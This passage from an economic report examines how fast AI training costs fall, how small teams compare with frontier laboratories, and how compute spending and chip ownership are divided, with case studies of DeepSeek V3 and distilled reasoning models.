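GPT-2's rate may not hold for other levels of performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites figures implying that the cost of reaching 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet fell nearly fourfold a year between 2017 and 2021. It also cites a 2022 claim by the company Mosaic to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost, a fall of about threefold a year.

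Part of the fall in GPT-2's training cost came from removing waste. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* attributes the fall to $672 to about a tenfold saving from cheaper computation, threefold from better use of data and a little over twofold from running the chips more efficiently. OpenAI had probably passed the same text through the model about ten times, while Karpathy used fewer tokens and better text. Developers who already avoid such repetition cannot make that saving again. The tenfold figure for hardware is too high, because it uses a peak speed for the H100 that assumes a feature ordinary training does not use.

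Most estimates of yearly progress count only better methods, but a team that rents or buys chips also gains from falling hardware prices. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the performance per dollar of AI chips has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given level by m each year, the cost of reaching that level falls by a yearly factor of r = 1.49 × m.

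Estimates of m vary widely. A common figure is three, from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of pretraining. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at about three by tracking the price of running open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about four in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled four estimates and got 2.5.

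Estimates from recent models are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but describes its method as quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold.

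| Estimate | m (methods only) | r (with cheaper chips) | Wait for a $1 million team to afford a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | – | 2.5 | 5.0 years |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 analysis | 3 | 4.5 | 3.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 10 | 15 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 24 | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 89 | 1.0 year |

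The high estimates rest on very few models, because developers rarely disclose their training compute. In an extreme example from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. Developers may also tune their models to the benchmarks that researchers use to compare them.

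Distillation also inflates m. A small model trained on a larger model's outputs needs little compute of its own, and researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation does save compute for a team that only wants to catch up, but someone else must first have trained the stronger model and allowed access to its outputs.

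The low estimates have the opposite problem because they mostly leave out gains from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Ho's best guess for m is about 10, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. With chips improving at the same rate, that range implies a wait of one to four years.

Like fast.ai's $40, the formula covers the final run only, and it assumes that the small team can learn the newer methods.

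### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the same efficiency gain. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys better performance. They took the terms from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which had applied them to training with less data.

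Suppose r is four, and a large developer spends $100 million a year on its best model while a small team spends $1 million. After one year, the small team can train a model that would have cost $4 million a year earlier, and the large developer can train one that would have cost $400 million. The small team can now reach an old level, but the large developer still has 100 times as much effective compute and still reaches each new level first.

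Some methods, such as distillation, let followers reach a known level of performance cheaply but do little to improve the best model. By contrast, several of the changes DeepSeek made for its V3 model should also work at the largest scales, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*. A richer company can adopt them in a larger run.

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a large budget now brings no useful improvement on that task. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may still keep its customers, for example by building its model into products they already use. A tiny lead can also be worth a lot in a direct contest such as automated trading, where a slightly faster program takes the profit.

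### Why cheaper training can raise total spending

Epoch AI argues that better training methods will lead companies to buy more chips, not fewer, as many commentators expected after DeepSeek's models drew attention in early 2025. These methods make a large run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a more capable model. They also make AI cheaper to use, so customers buy more of it. If AI can replace other things that companies pay for, above all labour, customers will increase their use by more than the price falls, and total spending will rise.

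Supporters of this view often invoke the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. Epoch AI considers it a poor guide because the effect varies from market to market. Efficiency has often raised total water use, but better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved fuel.

The history of computers offers evidence for both rising and falling spending on AI. Computing became more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006, and spending on computers grew from a negligible share of US output in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000. The share then fell, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Epoch AI expects spending on AI to avoid this saturation if AI can do most of the work that people do, but to fall if progress stops at chatbots.

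Spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold while methods have improved rapidly. Efficiency gains therefore don't always reduce spending, but we can't tell from this trend how much of the rise they caused. Investors might have spent nearly as much without them, because scaling laws predicted that larger training runs would produce better models.

The budget for training a frontier model grows each year by a factor g, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.5. Training compute grows faster, at fivefold a year, because each dollar buys more computation than it did the year before.

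A team with a fixed budget has to wait longer for each new frontier model than for the one before. The frontier run costs g times as much each year, which adds ln(g)/ln(r) years to the wait. With g = 3.5 and r = 4.5, that is ten months. The team therefore takes about 22 months to match each year of frontier progress, so it advances at a little over half the leader's speed. A team whose budget also grew 3.5-fold a year would stay the same number of years behind.

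This growth may slow. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will prefer to expand in steps, checking the returns before each one, and that these steps are getting longer. If g fell to 1.5, the wait would grow by only about three months a year.

### The meek-models argument

Gundlach and colleagues, the MIT group that compared LSTMs with Transformers, call a model with a fixed training budget "meek". They argue that although a meek model falls ever more years behind a frontier model whose budget keeps growing, the lag may eventually make little difference, because extra compute improves the frontier model less and less.

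Their example starts with both developers spending $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year and methods 2.8-fold, and both developers benefit. The frontier developer also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. If C₀ is the starting compute, the difference in loss after t years is

gap = a × (1.4 × 2.8)^(−αt) × C₀^(−α) − a × (1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^(−αt) × C₀^(−α)

With the 2022 law, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years, then shrinks to 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty. With the 2020 exponent, it peaks after about nine years. Both models' avoidable error falls towards zero, so once the frontier model has removed most of its own, the gap can only shrink.

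The spending assumption cannot hold that long, because after twenty years the frontier run would cost over $100 trillion, about what the world economy produces in a year. Slower spending growth would strengthen the argument, though, because the meek model would have less to catch up with. Gundlach and colleagues found that a sudden slowdown made little difference to the gap.

A more serious problem is that models with similar loss can differ greatly in ability. In the same example, the frontier model's avoidable error after ten years is only a seventh of the meek model's, and a user who needs long chains of correct steps would notice. In 2026, Fogelson and colleagues, from the same MIT group, proved that the performance gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure without one, it closes only if performance grows more slowly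 than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which rises from just 3.83 to 4.09 between 10²⁰ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. It has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues model a frontier whose horizon doubles every seven months and a fixed-budget model that advances at 55 percent of the frontier's speed, both starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Their constants imply horizons of about 400 hours for the frontier model and 9.5 hours for the fixed-budget model by spring 2030. On one-hour tasks, however, the frontier model would succeed 99 percent of the time and the fixed-budget model 87 percent. By 2033 the horizons would be about 14,000 and 67 hours, but the success rates on one-hour tasks would differ by less than three percentage points.

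They present these as stylised estimates, and progress has already been faster than they assumed. In the METR data that Tadepalli uses, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and faster doubling makes the difference in horizon grow more quickly.

So the meek-models argument holds for work with a natural limit, such as sorting photographs or checking short pieces of code. In chess, for example, a cheap phone can already beat any human player. The argument fails where doing longer tasks or getting better results always adds value, and probably where systems compete directly. Chess engines, for instance, still gain from more compute when they play each other.

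People who only want to run a model may catch up sooner than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year. A user with a fixed budget can then run a model nine times larger each year, until it is as large as the best one, provided a developer trains that model and makes it available. Their evidence for catching up is also stronger for running models than for training them. Cheap-to-run models had moved closer to the best models on one benchmark, but the comparison by model size was inconclusive, with slight signs that the gap was steady or growing.

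The argument also depends on every model learning from the same human text. As models get closer to predicting that text perfectly, they run out of things to learn from it. Reinforcement learning and text written by AI give developers new training material, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for models trained on it. A developer with more compute could keep finding harder problems for its model to practise on.

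Finally, both developers have the same methods in this calculation. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Suppose the small team's methods improve only 1.5-fold a year while the leader's still improve 2.8-fold. With Fogelson and colleagues' other assumptions unchanged, the small team would advance at 29 percent of the leader's speed instead of 55 percent. Its scores would still converge with the leader's on a test with a maximum score, but much later.

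## What frontier development costs and who owns the computers

The scaling-law calculations of waiting times compare only the budgets for a single training run. A company that builds a frontier model also pays for the experiments before that run, the training stages after it, its researchers, and the chips that answer users' questions. Developers kept these costs private until 2026, when three of them published their accounts in order to sell shares to the public. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai did so in January, and Anthropic did in October.

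### Three prices for one training run

Even the cost of the final training run depends on how it is calculated. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4's training hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The run itself used up only about $40 million in hardware value and electricity, because the chips kept most of their value. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those from this second method. That would put GPT-4 at around $80 million, close to the $100 million usually quoted.

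The $40 million is an amortised cost, which charges the run for the value its chips lose while it lasts:

amortised cost ≈ value of the chips at the start × (hours of training ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 reflects how quickly chips lose value as newer ones come out. Using a $30,000 chip for 90 days adds about $2,400 to the cost of a training run.

The relevant price depends on the buyer. A company with other work for the chips pays something near the amortised cost. A newcomer has to raise the purchase price upfront or pay a cloud company's markup.

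Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Pay for research staff, including company shares, accounted for 29 to 49 percent, computing hardware for 47 to 64 percent and energy for 2 to 6 percent. The estimates exclude data, so licences and human-written training examples would add to the cost.

### The experiments around the final run

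For those four models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final training run. Company accounts now suggest larger multiples. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on research compute with the likely training cost of the models they released, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute per $1 of final run |
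|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10 |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8 |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 to Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4 |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D totals, while OpenAI's comes from press reports. Denain and Wu inferred the cost of the final runs with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's top speed × share of top speed achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

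The cost estimates are based on chips reaching 15 to 35 percent of their top speed in pretraining and renting for $1.50 to $3 an hour. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, those ranges alone put the cost anywhere from $12 million to $56 million. The shares in the table could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, but even then final runs would take less than half of the money at all three companies. Without its video model, Hailuo, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, although that figure is too low because Hailuo's research costs remain in the total.

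The rest of the money goes on trial runs at various sizes, unreleased models, basic research, and synthetic data generated by existing models. Trial runs that prepare for a large one are often called "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic explains that a laboratory wants to be sure of its method before it commits so much compute to one run. xAI's Grok 4 may illustrate this risk. Its pretraining used more data than any earlier model's, but it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements in method that its rivals had found.

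These multiples of four to ten are far smaller than the multiple in the speedrun, where Prime Intellect's agents used 10,000 times as much compute on the search as on the winning run. No laboratory could repeat a $500 million run thousands of times, so even the richest developers have to experiment on much smaller models and rely on results that may not hold at large scale.

The price of the final training run, which is the figure DeepSeek gave for its V3 model, is therefore a poor guide to the cost of inventing a model. It is a better guide to the cost of repeating one, because a follower who knows what works can skip many of the experiments. Followers who skip them should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs. MiniMax does, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. In a separate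 article, Epoch AI doubts that copying helps poorer laboratories much, because both Chinese companies still use far more compute for experiments than for final runs, and richer laboratories can copy them in return.

These estimates include reinforcement learning and other later training stages in the final run. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore makes the same number of FLOPs more expensive.

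### Training models and serving customers

Anthropic's prospectus is the best source on how a leading laboratory divides its computing. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the figures in the first three rows, and Tom's Hardware estimated those in the last two.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
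|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Serving free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic's share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to about two-thirds, although its revenue grew 14-fold. That share includes Claude use by Anthropic's own staff, so it overstates spending on research. Anthropic also had too little compute to meet customer demand, and would have spent more on serving customers if it had had more chips. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's 2018 estimate that inference made up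 most neural network computing covered the whole field, and does not describe today's frontier companies.

Compute is also the largest item in the overall budget. Anthropic had operating costs of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, based on figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Compute made up 53 percent of the costs. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, which the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reproduced, put compute at 57 to 70 percent of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai.

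The filing also provides a check on outside estimates. Epoch AI used press reports about Anthropic's finances to estimate its 2025 compute spending at $6.8 billion. The accounts that leaked before the share sale gave $7.3 billion for infrastructure, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). Epoch AI's figure was about 7 percent too low, which is good for an outside estimate.

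*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports spending of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year.

### The largest known runs

The largest training run that outsiders can estimate is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a September 2026 summary by Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million, or about $2 per GPU-hour. It used more than six million times the chip-hours of fast.ai's 18-minute run, on much faster chips than fast.ai had. Epoch AI inferred these figures from what xAI had revealed about the previous model, Grok 3, and from assumptions about how far the company had scaled up. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's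 records to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. By extending the trend, Epoch AI expects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027.

Estimates differ on how fast the cost of frontier training runs is rising. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the biggest runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, a rate that would take the most expensive run to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI estimates 3.5-fold annual growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and finds a tenfold rise between GPT-4 in March 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year.

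Secrecy probably explains much of the gap. The database can include only runs whose compute somebody can estimate, and the leading American laboratories say little about theirs. Judging from its accounts, Anthropic spent around $600 million on final training runs in the first half of 2026, if those runs took a tenth of its research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. This rough guess could be well off, because the tenth comes from OpenAI and Anthropic's figure for research compute includes internal use.

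### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, which counts only leading AI chips. Google alone held about a quarter. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the largest American owners, and their share has been falling.

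Epoch AI infers these shares from a few disclosed totals. Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. According to its notes on method, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the customers, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" based on its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU with the same rating count equally even if one is better at a particular job.

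OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest users of AI chips but own very little hardware. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

| Laboratory | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose machines | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | rented, largely from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Nvidia GPUs |
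| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | its parent company's | Google TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | rented, mostly from Amazon and Google | Amazon Trainium, Google TPUs, Nvidia GPUs |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | its parent company's, plus some rented | mostly Nvidia GPUs |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | its own | Nvidia GPUs |

OpenAI's figure is the most certain because the company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how much of the parent company's computing power goes to frontier models rather than search, advertising or cloud customers. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run the two laboratories' models for their own customers.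 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including these chips would add about a quarter to each total.

The five laboratories together used roughly 6 million H100-equivalents, between a third and two-fifths of the 16 million or so that were probably running. The rest did other work, such as ranking posts and advertisements, generating images, and running open-weight models and those of smaller companies. The share left for this other work could disappear quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their use each year while the total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. Josh You of Epoch AI, who gives this example, calls it naive. It mainly shows that the two companies cannot keep growing faster than everybody else for long.

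Few organisations could afford enough computing capacity to appear in the table. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts would have cost about $72 billion up front, whereas the company reportedly spent $16 billion on renting compute in 2025. The owners are spending far more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the AI capital spending of the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion this year.

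### What the laboratories owe their landlords

Renting at this scale involves far longer commitments than fast.ai's 18 minutes on Amazon's machines. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the machines, though payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. Together, the three contracts equal about four years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 rate of $17 billion a quarter.

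Published totals for all of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to more than $895 billion because they cover different things. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) traces the lowest figure to an earlier, confidential prospectus and the $807 billion figure to a MarketWatch calculation that combined firm commitments with potential spending. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) uses the October filing. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the highest figure comes from Anthropic's amended November filing and covers more than infrastructure. About $448 billion of that total falls due before the end of 2030.

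Some of Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and along with Microsoft they sell it computing power, resell Claude to their own customers and offer rival models. SpaceX competes with it through Grok, yet agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic the whole Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX could be worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). OpenAI depends heavily on Microsoft. Its leaked 2025 accounts show that close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, though Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* treats the figures as reported because OpenAI has not filed them.

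Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) argues that the real power increasingly lies with the cloud companies, which get paid whichever model a customer prefers. Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on them. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, outside partners provide land, power and day-to-day operation, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years before interest. Only a company whose customers and investors can cover that cost has this option.

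Small developers use the same suppliers without this bargaining power. MiniMax rents all of its research compute, and Z.ai rents most of its own. Fast.ai could rent 16 machines because Amazon had spare ones to rent out cheaply. In 2026, however, the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30 percent, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. Howard was right that a small team can rent the hardware that large companies use, but the price now depends partly on how much of it those companies want.

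### Does a frontier developer need its own chip?

Frontier developers have succeeded with several kinds of chip. OpenAI trained GPT-4 and xAI trained Grok 4 on Nvidia GPUs, which any company with enough money can order. Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and does not publish the split. At the end of 2025, much of its compute was at an Amazon campus in Indiana, which held about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 chips. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all reached the frontier on chips that other companies designed, so a developer does not need to design its own chips to get there.

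Designing its own chips probably lowers a company's costs, because it pays roughly what the chips cost to make and avoids Nvidia's profit margin. Google's TPUs make it the largest owner of compute, according to Epoch AI. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) lists custom chips among the lasting cost advantages of the leading laboratories, along with volume discounts, research talent and accumulated know-how, though this is an investment analyst's judgement rather than a measurement.

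The saving is limited because accelerators make up, on average, 44 percent of the amortised cost of hardware and energy, as Cottier and colleagues estimate. The rest goes on servers, networking and power. Halving the price of the chips would therefore cut that cost by about 22 percent. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, accounts for 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, and a company that designs its own processor still has to buy it from a specialist manufacturer. A 22 percent saving is worth more than $100 million on a run like Grok 4's, but a rival could make up for it with a somewhat better training method.

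Large customers can also get much of the benefit without designing chips themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google develop TPUs and have them made, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. They amount to 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Anthropic has five-year leases on TPU equipment, and it says that using several kinds of chip reduces its costs and its dependence on any one supplier.

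In 2018 Howard objected that TPU customers had to accept Google's chip, software and cloud as a package, and that programmers could not write code directly for the chip. The first objection no longer applies to a customer of Anthropic's size, which can lease the equipment and have another company run the data center. The second matters less now that nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which consist mostly of the matrix multiplications that TPUs do well. Google has built a frontier model, Gemini, on TPUs.

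The objections still partly hold for a small team. The NanoGPT speedrun and Parameter Golf both ran on Nvidia H100s, so the training recipes that small developers share work on Nvidia hardware first. Anthropic wrote its own software to distribute work across four families of chip, which takes engineers that a group like fast.ai does not have. Such a team gives up savings like those that Google's rented TPUs offered in DAWNBench.

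### Who publishes AI research

Concern about unequal access to compute predates these bills. Two studies tried to measure its effect on research by counting papers and models.

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. They treated the 2012 ImageNet contest, which AlexNet won, as a surprise that made GPUs important to AI but not to most other fields of computer science. They combined conferences from those other fields into a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture used to estimate how AI conferences would have developed without deep learning. The estimated effect of deep learning is the difference between the real AI conferences and this mixture.

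| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms (Fortune Global 500) | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The change for firms is large, since they had averaged only 23 papers a year per computer science conference. The study gives good evidence that deep learning changed who publishes, but weaker evidence that compute was the reason. Firms also had private data and paid high salaries. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large firms hired away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Elite universities gained almost as much as firms, partly by writing papers with them, which suggests that connections and talent mattered as well as hardware. The evidence on compute itself comes from the papers' wording, which shows that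 large firms published more on deep learning than universities did.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measures compute more directly. It covers 650 notable models and counts a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. University laboratories produced about 65 percent of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams working only in industry produced 81 percent of them. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, industry alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

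In 2,333 papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, teams with industry members reported using hardware five times as powerful on average as academic teams did, and about 30 percent of them had better equipment than the best-equipped academic team. This gap is much smaller than the one between a university's computing power and that of a frontier training run, because most industry papers do not describe frontier models.

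Besiroglu and colleagues give several reasons for the divide besides money. Running a large cluster takes specialised engineers, while academic projects are often the work of one doctoral student and a few colleagues. Many leading industrial laboratories belong to, or work with, companies that sell cloud computing. Academics also study a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute, so some of the fall in their share of large models may be a choice. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, many academics turned to studying it, and the number of NeurIPS papers about BERT-type models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

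Both studies are ageing, and the newer *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), a review of the effects on human rights in Europe, adds no new counts. It cites both as evidence that universities may be unable to check companies' claims about their strongest systems. Barnett's study of pretraining innovations is more useful here. Many of the innovations needed little compute, yet few came from academic groups. If compute alone had kept universities out, they should have produced more of the low-compute ones.

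Counts of papers show who takes part in open research, which matters if outsiders are to check companies' claims about their systems, but they are a poor measure of who can build the strongest systems. A conference paper may describe a small improvement to a small model, and a company that becomes more secretive as its models improve will publish less. For example, OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, so a count of its technical papers in 2023 would have missed its most capable model.

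## Large models built on small budgets, and how close they come

Since late 2024, several developers have reported training large language models for a few million dollars or less. To judge such a report, a reader needs to know what the budget paid for, whether the team relied on someone else's stronger model, how many kinds of task the new model can do, and how close it came to the best model of the time.

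### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the time that 2,048 H800 GPUs spent on the final run:

2,664,000 (pretraining) + 119,000 (training on longer passages) + 5,000 (later stages) = 2,788,000 GPU-hours

DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, a fair estimate of what a team renting the same hours would have paid. The total leaves out earlier research and trial experiments, according to the technical report.

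In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many commentators ignored the exclusion and compared the $5.6 million with the whole budgets of American laboratories. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, replied that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. Both figures can be right, since the $5.6 million covers about 57 days on 2,048 chips and the larger figure covers buying a whole fleet.

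The cost of developing V3 probably lies between them. If DeepSeek's research compute cost four to ten times as much as its final run, as it did at the three companies in Denain and Wu's study, the total was $22 million to $56 million.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a fairer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older for much less. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip sales to China, but his account fits the general fall in training costs. If costs fall fourfold a year, a $30 million run would cost about $11 million eight and a half months later. On those assumptions, DeepSeek's run cost about half that.

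DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. A team starting from nothing would also need the $5.6 million that V3 cost, but DeepSeek had released V3's parameters, so anyone could start from them for free. On mathematics and programming tests, R1 came close to o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months before R1's release.

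### Copying a stronger model

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that its web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer who uses recent web text has the same problem, so few new models are wholly independent of frontier models.

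In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, answers a large set of questions, and the developer trains a weaker model, the student, to predict each token of those answers. The student learns more from each token if the developer trains it to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, but companies that sell access to closed models reveal little beyond the text.

Distillation takes little compute because the teacher model has already produced the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model may make many attempts before it produces one correct chain of reasoning, while a student model only has to learn the chain that worked.

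*s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The researchers selected these from 59,000 they had collected. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost about $21 at $3 an hour. The model's score on a set of hard competition problems rose from 27 to 57 percent, compared with 45 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview.

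The $21 excludes the cost of generating the reasoning examples and, more importantly, of pretraining the student model. Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B, over 100,000 times as much as seven H100-hours can supply. The gain was also uneven. On graduate-level science questions, the new model scored 60 percent, compared with 73 percent for o1-preview. The experiment is good evidence that a capable model can learn to reason at length from very few examples, but not that anyone can build such a model for $21.

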